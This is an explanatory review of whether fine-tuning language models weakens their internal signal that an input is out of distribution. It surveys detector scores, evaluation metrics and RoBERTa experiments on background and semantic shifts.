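# Does Alignment Fine-Tuning Weaken a Language Model's Internal Signal That an Input Is Unusual?

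## What it means for a model to register an unusual input

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to assign a probability to each possible next piece. Both the activations and the probabilities often differ between familiar and unfamiliar text, even though nobody trained the model to distinguish the two. Any such difference is called a novelty signal. A model registers an unusual input if someone could measure this signal, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

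Developers rarely release a model to the public straight after this first stage of training. They first use alignment fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers until it behaves as a helpful assistant. This changes the weights the model uses to compute its activations, so it may also change the novelty signal. Researchers disagree about whether the signal gets stronger or weaker, and few have measured the change stage by stage in a chat model.

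Detecting unusual inputs matters because it lets a system do something other than guess. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers, the models that sort inputs into fixed categories, often "fail silently" by giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Their example is a diagnostic model that labels a difficult case like any other when it should pass it to a doctor. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a model trained to summarise news articles receives a cooking recipe. If the system detects the mismatch, it can tell the user that it cannot provide a summary. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, also list asking a person for help and gathering more information as possible responses. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in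 *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, similarly argue that detectors for large general-purpose models can bring in human oversight before an overconfident error does damage.

Detecting unusual inputs is commonly called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than a chosen set of ordinary inputs.

### From pretraining to an aligned model

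Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one family of models, which makes the sequence easy to follow. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. They then produced the base model through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have seen a good deal of text that looks like an assistant's. This makes it harder to attribute differences between a base model and its aligned version to alignment training alone.

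Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate responses written by a person or another model, by raising the probability of each response's tokens given the prompt. Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

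None of these objectives contains a term for distinguishing familiar text from unfamiliar text, so any change in the novelty signal during training is a side effect, unless the training data include responses that remark on unusual inputs.

As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes, a language model reads text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state for every token. A hidden state is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 vectors. Each state can draw on earlier positions in the text but not later ones. The model generates its answer from the final layer's state at the last position.

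To compare whole texts, researchers must choose one vector to represent each text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses the hidden state of a marker at the beginning of the text. This works for RoBERTa, the model they studied, because every position in it can draw on every other. In a chat model, the state at the first position holds no information about the rest of the text, so a researcher would use the state at the last token or an average over all tokens. Researchers must also choose which layer to take the vector from. Two studies of a model's hidden state may therefore have measured quite different vectors.

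### Unusual compared with what

A text is unusual only relative to a reference set, the collection of inputs that count as ordinary. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, leaves the definition of this set to the application. Choosing a reference set for a language model is difficult because there are at least three candidates.

An input can be judged unusual against the pretraining corpus, the alignment data or the data for one task. The pretraining corpus covers so much that *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between inside and outside as blurry. A cooking recipe is certainly inside, since Ettinger and colleagues found enough variety in their web text to sort it into 24 topics, one of which was food and dining. In the alignment data, a user asking for a recipe is ordinary, while a recipe pasted in with no request is less so.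 If the task is summarising a set of news articles, any recipe is out of place.

Most research on OOD detection in text uses task data as the reference set. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, explain in a footnote that they define "in-distribution" by the task dataset, not the pretraining data. This choice is practical because few developers publish their pretraining corpora, but it limits what a result can show. A model that stops separating film reviews from restaurant reviews after fine-tuning may still separate ordinary chat requests from strange ones. A fair comparison before and after training also has to use the same reference set, because otherwise both the model and the meaning of "unusual" would change.

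### Kinds of unusual input

Arora and colleagues divide unusual texts by what has changed. They assume that a representation of a text splits into semantic features, which depend on the label a classifier should give, and background features, which do not. In a background shift, the style, length, domain or source changes while the task's classes stay the same. In their example of a move from film reviews to book reviews, words of praise such as "best" still appear, but "movie" is replaced by "book". In a semantic shift, the meaning changes, as when a text belongs to a class or topic absent from the reference set. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

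Unusual inputs also differ in how far they lie from the reference set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes near OOD inputs as close to the training data and easy to confuse with it, and far OOD inputs as plainly different and easy to detect. Suppose the reference set consists of polite requests to book, change or cancel a flight, such as "Please book me a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday."

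| Input | Kind of shift | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "need 2 get 2 oslo fri, cheapest u got" | Background | Near |
| "May I have a meal voucher for last night's delay?" | Semantic | Near |
| "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees and grease a shallow tin." | Both | Far |

Authors disagree on how the two distinctions fit together. *OpenOOD* calls an image near if it has only a semantic shift and far if it also has an obvious change of domain. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) counts either kind of shift as near. The tutorial uses "near" to mean near in a model's own feature space, but fine-tuning moves the features, so the same sentence could be near for one version of a model and far for another. It is safer to base the labels on the texts themselves.

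Researchers also disagree about whether a system should refuse an input with only a background shift. The flight request in text-message spelling, for example, has a good answer. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier copes well with the new style, it may be better to adapt the model than to flag the input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, prefer caution where wrong predictions have serious consequences. This disagreement affects how much losing the signal would matter, because losing a signal for spelling is a smaller problem than losing a signal for requests that the system cannot handle.

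### Three places to read the signal

A researcher can look for the signal in the model's hidden states, in its token probabilities, or in what it says when asked. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals and a probe, which is a small model or formula fitted to those states while the language model stays fixed. Using token probabilities requires less, but Yang and colleagues point out that companies often withhold them when they offer a model only through an online interface. Any user can read the model's written answer.

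The model computes its probabilities from its hidden states and picks the words of its answer according to those probabilities. A difference between unusual and normal inputs can be present at an early step without affecting a later one. Laubrock distinguishes encoding, in which the model represents a property of the text, from readout, in which that representation shapes the answer. An assistant might have hidden states that clearly distinguish a garbled contract from normal ones and still reply, when asked, that the contract looks fine.

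Laubrock uses signal detection theory, from psychology, to distinguish two ways such a reply can go wrong. The model may have poor sensitivity, meaning its answers don't separate the two kinds of input well, or a skewed criterion, meaning it gives one answer more readily than the other. A model that almost always replies "this looks normal" may have a skewed criterion but good sensitivity, which would show in the probabilities it gives to "normal" and "unusual" but not in a count of its replies.

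### How detectors score an input

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, with higher scores for more ordinary inputs. It accepts the input as ordinary if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold, and flags it as unusual otherwise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of ordinary inputs, typically 95%. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of unusual inputs, which helps because nobody can collect every kind in advance.

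Two common scores use hidden states. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the mean of the reference set, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a score for neural classifiers:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

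Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state, $\mu_c$ is the mean state of class $c$ in the reference set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the states vary around their class means. If the reference set has no classes, a single mean replaces the class means. The formula works at any layer.

A case with two dimensions shows what the scaling does. Let the mean be $(0,0)$, and let the reference set have variance 4 along the first direction and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between them. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

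$$\frac{2^2}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.$$

The point $(2,0)$ is one standard deviation out, where many ordinary inputs lie, while $(0,2)$ is four standard deviations out, in a direction where ordinary inputs hardly vary. If fine-tuning spread the reference set along the second direction until its variance there was also 4, the squared distance of $(0,2)$, measured in standard deviations, would drop from 16 to 1 even though the point had not moved. A detector can therefore miss an unusual input because training has spread out the ordinary ones.

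The formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that inverse exists only if the reference set holds more than 4,096 examples. With fewer, researchers have to simplify or adjust the matrix. The distance also works best when states form roughly bell-shaped clouds around their means, which real states may not do.

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues drops that assumption. It first divides each hidden state by its length, so that only direction counts, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th closest member of the reference set:

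$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

With $k=1$, a single stray example in the reference set could make an odd input look ordinary, so researchers use larger values. Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$ for one image dataset and $k=200$ for another.

Perplexity uses token probabilities. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

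If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Surprising text has high perplexity, so the score is $1/\text{PPL}(x)$. The average over tokens keeps long texts from looking unusual merely because they are long. Perplexity has no explicit reference set, and compares a text with whatever the model has trained on. To tie it to a particular set, Arora and colleagues first trained a small language model on that set. (Their formula leaves out the minus sign, so what they label "PPL" is the inverse of the usual quantity.)

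The maximum softmax probability belongs to classifiers. A classifier produces a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p(y=k \mid x), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline for detecting unusual inputs, but warned that it is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Part of the reason is that softmax exponentiates the model's raw scores, so a small gap between them can produce a high probability. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and scores of 4 and 0 give 0.98. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so a researcher can use the highest next-token probability instead, but this may be low because the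 sentence has many good continuations.

The scores also respond to different kinds of shift. Write $s$ for the semantic features of a text and $b$ for its background features. If, as Arora and colleagues assume, $b$ is independent of both $s$ and the label $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background cancels out because $p(b)$ is the same for every class, so an ideal classifier would be equally confident about a restaurant review and a film review with the same words of praise. Perplexity, by contrast, is based on the estimated probability of the whole text, including the background. Real texts do not split so neatly, but the derivation explains why one score can fall while another holds steady, and why any claim that fine-tuning "weakens the signal" should specify which score is meant.

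### How researchers grade a detector

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random unusual input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to inputs it treats as more ordinary, and three ordinary inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 while two unusual ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The ordinary input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector has a signal that separates the inputs but ranks them in the wrong order.

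FPR95 is the share of unusual inputs that a detector accepts as ordinary when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. If it accepts 50 out of 200 unusual inputs, FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%. Chen and colleagues call this quantity FAR95. Arora and colleagues use FAR95 for the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unusual ones, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

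Neither measure accounts for how rare unusual inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unusual, a detector set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs will raise about 50 false alarms for every unusual input, even if it catches all the unusual ones. A drop in AUROC after fine-tuning shows that the detector has become worse at separating unusual inputs from ordinary ones, but not whether it was good enough to use before.

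### Three views of what fine-tuning does

The debate began with experiments on small text classifiers, which led some researchers to think that fine-tuning erases the signal, because training on a narrow task removes general features of style and source that the task does not need. Others think fine-tuning sharpens the signal for the distinctions it trains on, because it separates the hidden states of different classes, which makes inputs from an unknown class easier to detect. The signal may also survive in the hidden states, with fine-tuning changing only whether it affects the model's answer.

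## The view that fine-tuning erases the signal

The main experiments suggesting that fine-tuning erases the novelty signal date from 2022 and 2023. The text experiments mostly use RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model of about 125 million parameters that learned to fill in hidden words. The researchers fine-tuned it to sort texts into fixed classes, so their results may or may not carry over to a chat model after RLHF.

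At the time, most researchers assumed that fine-tuning helped. They usually fine-tuned a model on the reference set and built a detector from the adapted model, expecting that hidden states tailored to the ordinary texts would make other texts stand out. Uppaal and colleagues tested this assumption by leaving out the fine-tuning.

### Detection without any fine-tuning

They compared the pretrained RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned in three ways. Cross-entropy training, the standard method for classifiers, raises the probability of the correct class. Task-adaptive pretraining first continues the fill-in-the-word training on the task's own texts for three epochs, or passes through the data, and then applies cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive training adds a term to cross-entropy that pulls together the hidden states of texts in the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. They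 fine-tuned each version for ten epochs.

Seven of the nine comparisons used 20NewsGroups, a collection of newsgroup posts that the classifier sorts by topic, as the reference set. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance, with the range across the three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Reference set | Unusual texts | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | SST-2 (short film-review extracts) | 0% | 8.7–9.4% |
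| 20NewsGroups | MNLI (sentences for testing inference) | 0% | 15.6–17.5% |
| 20NewsGroups | RTE (news and Wikipedia passages) | 0% | 24.8–35.2% |
| 20NewsGroups | IMDB (long film reviews) | 1.2% | 15.0–20.6% |
| 20NewsGroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 16.7–20.1% |
| 20NewsGroups | NewsCategory (news items) | 0% | 21.9–24.3% |
| 20NewsGroups | CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 0% | 18.9–23.0% |
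| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8–80.0% |
| NewsCategory, some classes | NewsCategory, other classes | 93.9% | 46.7–50.2% |

On RTE, the pretrained model accepted none of the unusual texts as ordinary, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8% of them. Detection worsened most when the task stayed the same and only the background changed, from long film reviews to short ones. In that case, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.893 after cross-entropy training.

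Uppaal and colleagues call the first seven rows semantic shifts. An image caption differs from a newsgroup post in source, style and length as well as topic, however, so in the terms used here these texts combine both kinds of shift. The last row comes much closer to a pure change of meaning, because both halves come from one news site and only the classes differ. Here the result reverses. The pretrained model did little better than guessing, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.550, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. (The main results print identical figures for cross-entropy and contrastive training on this pair. The epoch-by-epoch results give 0.887 for cross-entropy, so one row is probably a copy of the other.)

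The epoch-by-epoch figures also show when detection gets worse. With 20NewsGroups against RTE, FPR95 rose from 0% to 22.1% in the first epoch of cross-entropy training and reached 28.5% by the tenth. With IMDB against SST-2, it rose from 0.4% to 25.4% in the first epoch and reached 61.8% by the tenth, although accuracy on the film reviews barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.9%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. This is clearly good advice for the film reviews, since the last nine epochs added almost no accuracy and more than doubled FPR95. It would help less for the newsgroup posts, because most of the increase in FPR95 came in the first epoch and accuracy kept rising, from 79.1% to 85.8%.

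They explain this by the geometry of the model's hidden states. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts sit in one tight cluster, well away from other kinds of text, and the angle between the average hidden states of two topics is about 1.5 degrees. After one epoch of fine-tuning, that angle is about 90 degrees, and the posts within each topic have also spread out. The model places an unfamiliar text among the new clusters, near the topics it most resembles. The ordinary texts now occupy much more of the space, so the unfamiliar text is harder to distinguish from them.

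Two results complicate the idea that fine-tuning erases the signal. Uppaal and colleagues also ran an older contrastive method, and on 20NewsGroups against SST-2 its FPR95 was 71.3% with nearest-neighbour detection but 1.5% with Mahalanobis detection. The hidden states still held the distinction, but the nearest-neighbour detector failed to detect it. On RTE, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.945 between the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training, while the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.757 to 0.833 but stayed lower. A researcher who looked only at softmax scores during those epochs would have concluded that fine-tuning was strengthening the signal.

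### Background shifts against semantic shifts

Chen and colleagues tested the two kinds of shift separately, using four comparisons in which mainly the background changes and four in which mainly the meaning does. For background shifts, they paired the two film-review collections, and did the same with two collections for detecting abusive language, one of tweets and one of Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw). For semantic shifts, they held back some classes from two news collections and used the unknown requests supplied with two collections of requests to assistants. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each reference set for five epochs, kept the version that did best on held-out ordinary texts, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

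After fine-tuning, the average Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 93.3 to 72.3 (out of 100) for background shifts and rose from 74.2 to 88.5 for semantic shifts. The individual FPR95 figures vary much more than these averages suggest.

| Reference set | Unusual texts | Average length (tokens) | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 and 230 | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 and 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
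| Twitter | Jigsaw | 17 and 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 68 and 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| NewsCategory | Held-out classes | 30 and 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AGNews | Held-out classes | 23 and 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD | Unknown requests | 7 and 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC | Unknown requests | 8 and 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

The first row shows the most dramatic result in this literature. After a few epochs of training to tell favourable extracts from unfavourable ones, a detector that had missed one long review in ten thousand missed nine in ten. The second row repeats a comparison that Uppaal and colleagues made with the same model but different training settings. The two teams agree closely on the pretrained figure (1.5% and 0.4%) and roughly on the fine-tuned one (47.8% and 61.8%).

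Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models. After fine-tuning, average FPR95 on background shifts rose from 60.6% to 85.1% in BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and from 58.7% to 83.3% in the larger version of RoBERTa. The pattern also held when they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens instead of using only the one at the first position. Before fine-tuning, however, the larger RoBERTa missed about twice as many background shifts as the base version (58.7% against 29.9%), so not every model of the period had a strong pretrained signal.

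To find out what the fine-tuned model had lost, Chen and colleagues fitted probes to checkpoints of RoBERTa saved as it trained on SST-2. One probe predicted a sentence's length from its hidden state. The other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which tests for knowledge of normal word order. Neither property is very relevant to classifying the sentiment of film reviews. As training went on, accuracy on SST-2 rose, but both probes got worse and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

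This is good evidence that fine-tuning weakens general information about the form of a text. It is weaker evidence that this caused the detector to fail, since almost any two things that change steadily during training will correlate. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to interfere with the process, using a remedy from earlier work on images.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a new task: full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and linear probing, which trains only the "head", the final layer that turns features into an answer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training set, averaging 85.1% against 82.9%, but less accurate across ten sets of images that differed from the training set, averaging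 59.3% against 66.2%.

Their explanation starts from a simplified network that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and $v$ is the head. If $X$ holds the training inputs and $Y$ the correct outputs, the squared error and its gradient with respect to $B$ are

$$L = \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If the training inputs have no component along a direction $u$, so that $Xu = 0$, then $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$ and training never changes the features $Bu$. Training does change the features along directions that the training inputs span. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change distortion.

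A small example shows the harm. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has produced a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The training inputs all have $x_2 = 0$, and the head $v$ starts at zero. Linear probing finds $v = 2$, which is correct on all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, and with very small steps $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $vb_1 = 2$, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The model then fits the training inputs perfectly, but the feature is still 1 on the input $(0,1)$, so the model predicts 1.25 when the answer is 2.

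The problem arises because the untrained head changes the features while it learns. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the head would start at 2, so the error would already be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. On real images, this two-step method scored 68.9% on the shifted sets, better than either method alone. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not match this result. Even when they used the shifted images themselves to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing chosen in the same way.

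This work measures whether a model answers unusual inputs correctly, not whether its hidden states set those inputs apart, though defenders of the erasure view often cite it. In the example above, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both had a feature value of 1 before fine-tuning, and afterwards they have values of 1.60 and 1. The model now answers the unusual input wrongly, but a detector could now tell it from the ordinary one. Distortion in Kumar and colleagues' sense can therefore make detection easier. On Living-17, a collection of animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images only slightly further than those of shifted ones, by an average of 0.0188 against 0.0167.

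The theory also holds only under certain conditions. Full fine-tuning did better on shifted images when the pretrained features were poorer (71% against 66%) and when the new images closely resembled the old ones (92.3% against 82.7%).

### Attempts to keep or restore the signal

If fine-tuning harms detection by damaging pretrained features, then protecting those features should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of protection. Average FPR95 on background shifts was 81.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. An optimiser that penalises drift from the pretrained weights lowered it to 78.4%, and a tenfold higher learning rate for the head lowered it to 76.2%. The two-step method of Kumar and colleagues lowered it to 60.3% but missed more semantic shifts (41.6%, up from 33.9%). The pretrained model had missed 29.9% of background shifts, so the best of the three methods reversed about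 40% of the increase from fine-tuning.

All three helped, which supports the causal claim, but the gains were modest. This could mean that the features are hard to protect, or that damage to them is only part of the cause. A contrastive objective that keeps classes a set margin apart did better than any of the three, cutting misses on background shifts to 51.7% while raising those on semantic shifts only to 37.6%. This objective is meant to separate classes, not to preserve pretraining, so the amount of signal a classifier loses evidently depends on how it is trained.

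Freezing the network and training only the classifier head would keep the signal intact, but Uppaal and colleagues found that this made the classifier much less accurate. On 20NewsGroups, it reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after 10.

Chen and colleagues settled on keeping both models. Their score, GNOME, computes one Mahalanobis distance from the pretrained model's hidden states and another from the fine-tuned model's. The two distances are on different scales, so GNOME first standardises each using its mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over ordinary texts, and then takes the average:

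$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

If a text's fine-tuned distance is average but its pretrained distance is eight standard deviations above normal, the average of the two is still four standard deviations above normal, so the text stands out. GNOME missed 36.9% of background shifts and 36.1% of semantic ones, fairly close to the better model in each case. Combining two fine-tuned models from different random seeds did not improve detection of background shifts (81.4% missed), which rules out the possibility that any second model would have helped.

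GNOME is a practical option for developers and requires one extra run of the original model per input. However, it provides only limited evidence about erasure. It shows that the pretrained model contains information missing from the fine-tuned model's Mahalanobis distance. Because GNOME gets this information from the pretrained model, it cannot show whether the fine-tuned model still holds it in a form the distance does not detect.

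### Why a classifier might discard what it does not need

Nothing in a classifier's training objective tells it to delete information about style. The argument that it will do so anyway comes in its purest form from Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, a study of image classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs. They assume that training looks for a representation $z$ of the input $x$ that minimises

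$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, $y$ is the class, and $\beta$ sets how much the classes matter. The first term penalizes the model for everything it keeps about the input, and the second rewards it for keeping whatever helps to predict the class. Features that mark an image as a satellite photograph are the same for every class, so keeping them adds to the penalty without helping to predict the class, and the best representation drops them entirely.

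The proof holds only for a model that compresses as far as possible. Ordinary training minimises classification error without explicitly penalising the model for keeping information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice. They also say that their experiments do not measure the lost information directly. The results do fit the pattern in text. A nearest-neighbour detector using DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, missed 0.9% of images from other domains before fine-tuning and 25.4% after. For new classes from the same domain, the miss rate instead fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

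Evidence from the Mahalanobis distance suggests that a detector relies on information of little use for classification. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) splits a classifier's 512 final features into directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. Classification accuracy was 94.1% using the first nine directions and 20.5% using the remaining 503. Yet unusual inputs also stood out along those 503 directions, where ordinary inputs hardly vary. Training only for classification probably does little to preserve them.

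### How a feature fades

A model need not delete a feature for a detector to lose it. The feature may merely get smaller, although the Mahalanobis distance should be immune to that on its own. If fine-tuning multiplied every hidden state by some invertible matrix $A$, then a deviation $\delta$ from the mean would become $A\delta$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ would become $A\Sigma A^\top$. The squared distance would be

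$$(A\delta)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\delta) = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

exactly as before. If a feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, its standard deviation shrinks to a tenth as well, and an input that was six standard deviations out is still six standard deviations out. The nearest-neighbour score has no such protection, because it uses plain distances, in which a shrunken feature counts for less.

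The immunity ends when something else varies along the same direction and does not shrink. Suppose a feature records how formal a text is. Among ordinary texts it has variance 1, and an unusual text differs from their mean by 6. Other influences on the hidden state, which can be treated as noise, add a variance of 0.09 in the same direction. If fine-tuning multiplies the feature by $e$ and leaves the noise alone, the squared distance of the unusual text is

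$$\frac{(6e)^2}{e^2 + 0.09} = \frac{36e^2}{e^2+0.09}.$$

The last column of the table gives the FPR95 of a detector that uses only this feature, assuming that the feature's values for ordinary and unusual texts follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Size of the feature, $e$ | Squared distance | Unusual texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 18.0 | 1% |
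| 0.1 | 3.6 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 91% |

The feature can shrink to 30% of its original size with almost no effect on the detector. Detection collapses between 30% and 10%, where the noise (with a standard deviation of 0.3) begins to outweigh the feature. A detector can therefore keep working through a lot of fine-tuning and then fail quite quickly, even if no single training step makes a drastic change.

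In a real network, the noise need not be random and can come from any other property of ordinary texts that shares the direction, including the class differences that fine-tuning enlarges. Researchers can also introduce it themselves. When the reference set is too small to give a usable covariance matrix, they often add a small constant to the variance in every direction, which has the same effect as the 0.09 above. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adds such a constant in its Mahalanobis detector, but the detector works well there, on newer models that are left frozen.

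One plausible reason the feature would shrink is that each RoBERTa layer ends by rescaling its hidden states to a roughly constant overall size. If fine-tuning makes the part that separates the classes much larger, everything else has to take up a smaller share. This would weaken information about style even though the objective has no term for style.

The published results partly fit this account. In all seven comparisons with 20NewsGroups, the Mahalanobis distance held up better after fine-tuning than the nearest-neighbour score did, as one would expect if features had shrunk without vanishing. On RTE, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 28.5% after cross-entropy training, compared with 41.0% for the nearest-neighbour score. In Chen and colleagues' background shifts, however, the two scores did equally badly, at 81.0% each. Shrinking also isn't inevitable, since *Understanding and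 Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a case in which the gap between ordinary and shifted programs widened in the upper layers after fine-tuning.

The calculation also shows why "erased" may be too strong, since the feature is still in the hidden state at $e = 0.1$. A probe trained on labelled examples of formal and informal text might combine several faint traces of it, which a distance that treats all directions alike cannot do. But the probes for length and word order were also trained on labelled examples, 100,000 for each, and their accuracy still fell.

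### How much of the lost signal is length?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the pretrained model's near-perfect detection score may reflect little more than text length. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 extracts average 19, so counting words would separate most of them, and the probes confirm that the pretrained model's hidden states encode length. Since both datasets contain film reviews, a classifier that stops tracking length has lost nothing its users would miss.

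The text lengths in Chen and colleagues' comparisons strengthen the objection. Average lengths differ by a factor of four or twelve in all four background shifts but nearly match in all four semantic shifts. Length could therefore explain at least part of the finding that fine-tuning harms detection of background shifts and helps detection of semantic shifts. Pretrained detection was close to perfect only for the two film-review pairs, where the difference is twelvefold. With the tweets and Wikipedia comments, where it is fourfold, the pretrained model already missed 44% and 74%. Uppaal and colleagues' main comparison has the same weakness, since newsgroup posts average 289 tokens and RTE passages 48, though the team cut all texts off at 256.

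Defenders can reply first that length is by definition part of the background, along with style and source. A sudden change in input length often means that something upstream has changed, such as a form that now sends whole documents instead of titles. This is a fair point, but defenders who make it concede that the loss is narrower than "the model no longer registers unusual inputs", and that a word counter would recover some of the lost signal.

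A better reply uses the one comparison in which both sets of texts are long. Newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews average 289 and 230 tokens, and the 256-token limit brings them closer still. The pretrained model missed only 1.2% of the reviews, so its hidden states clearly separate the two by something other than length. Fine-tuning raised the misses to between 15.0% and 20.6%. If length explained most of the damage elsewhere, the damage here should be unusually small. Instead, it is larger than for SST-2, whose extracts are about fifteen times shorter than the newsgroup posts, and close to the figures for image captions. Film reviews also differ from newsgroup posts in topic, so the comparison is not a clean test of background shift, but it does show that fine-tuning weakens more than sensitivity to length.

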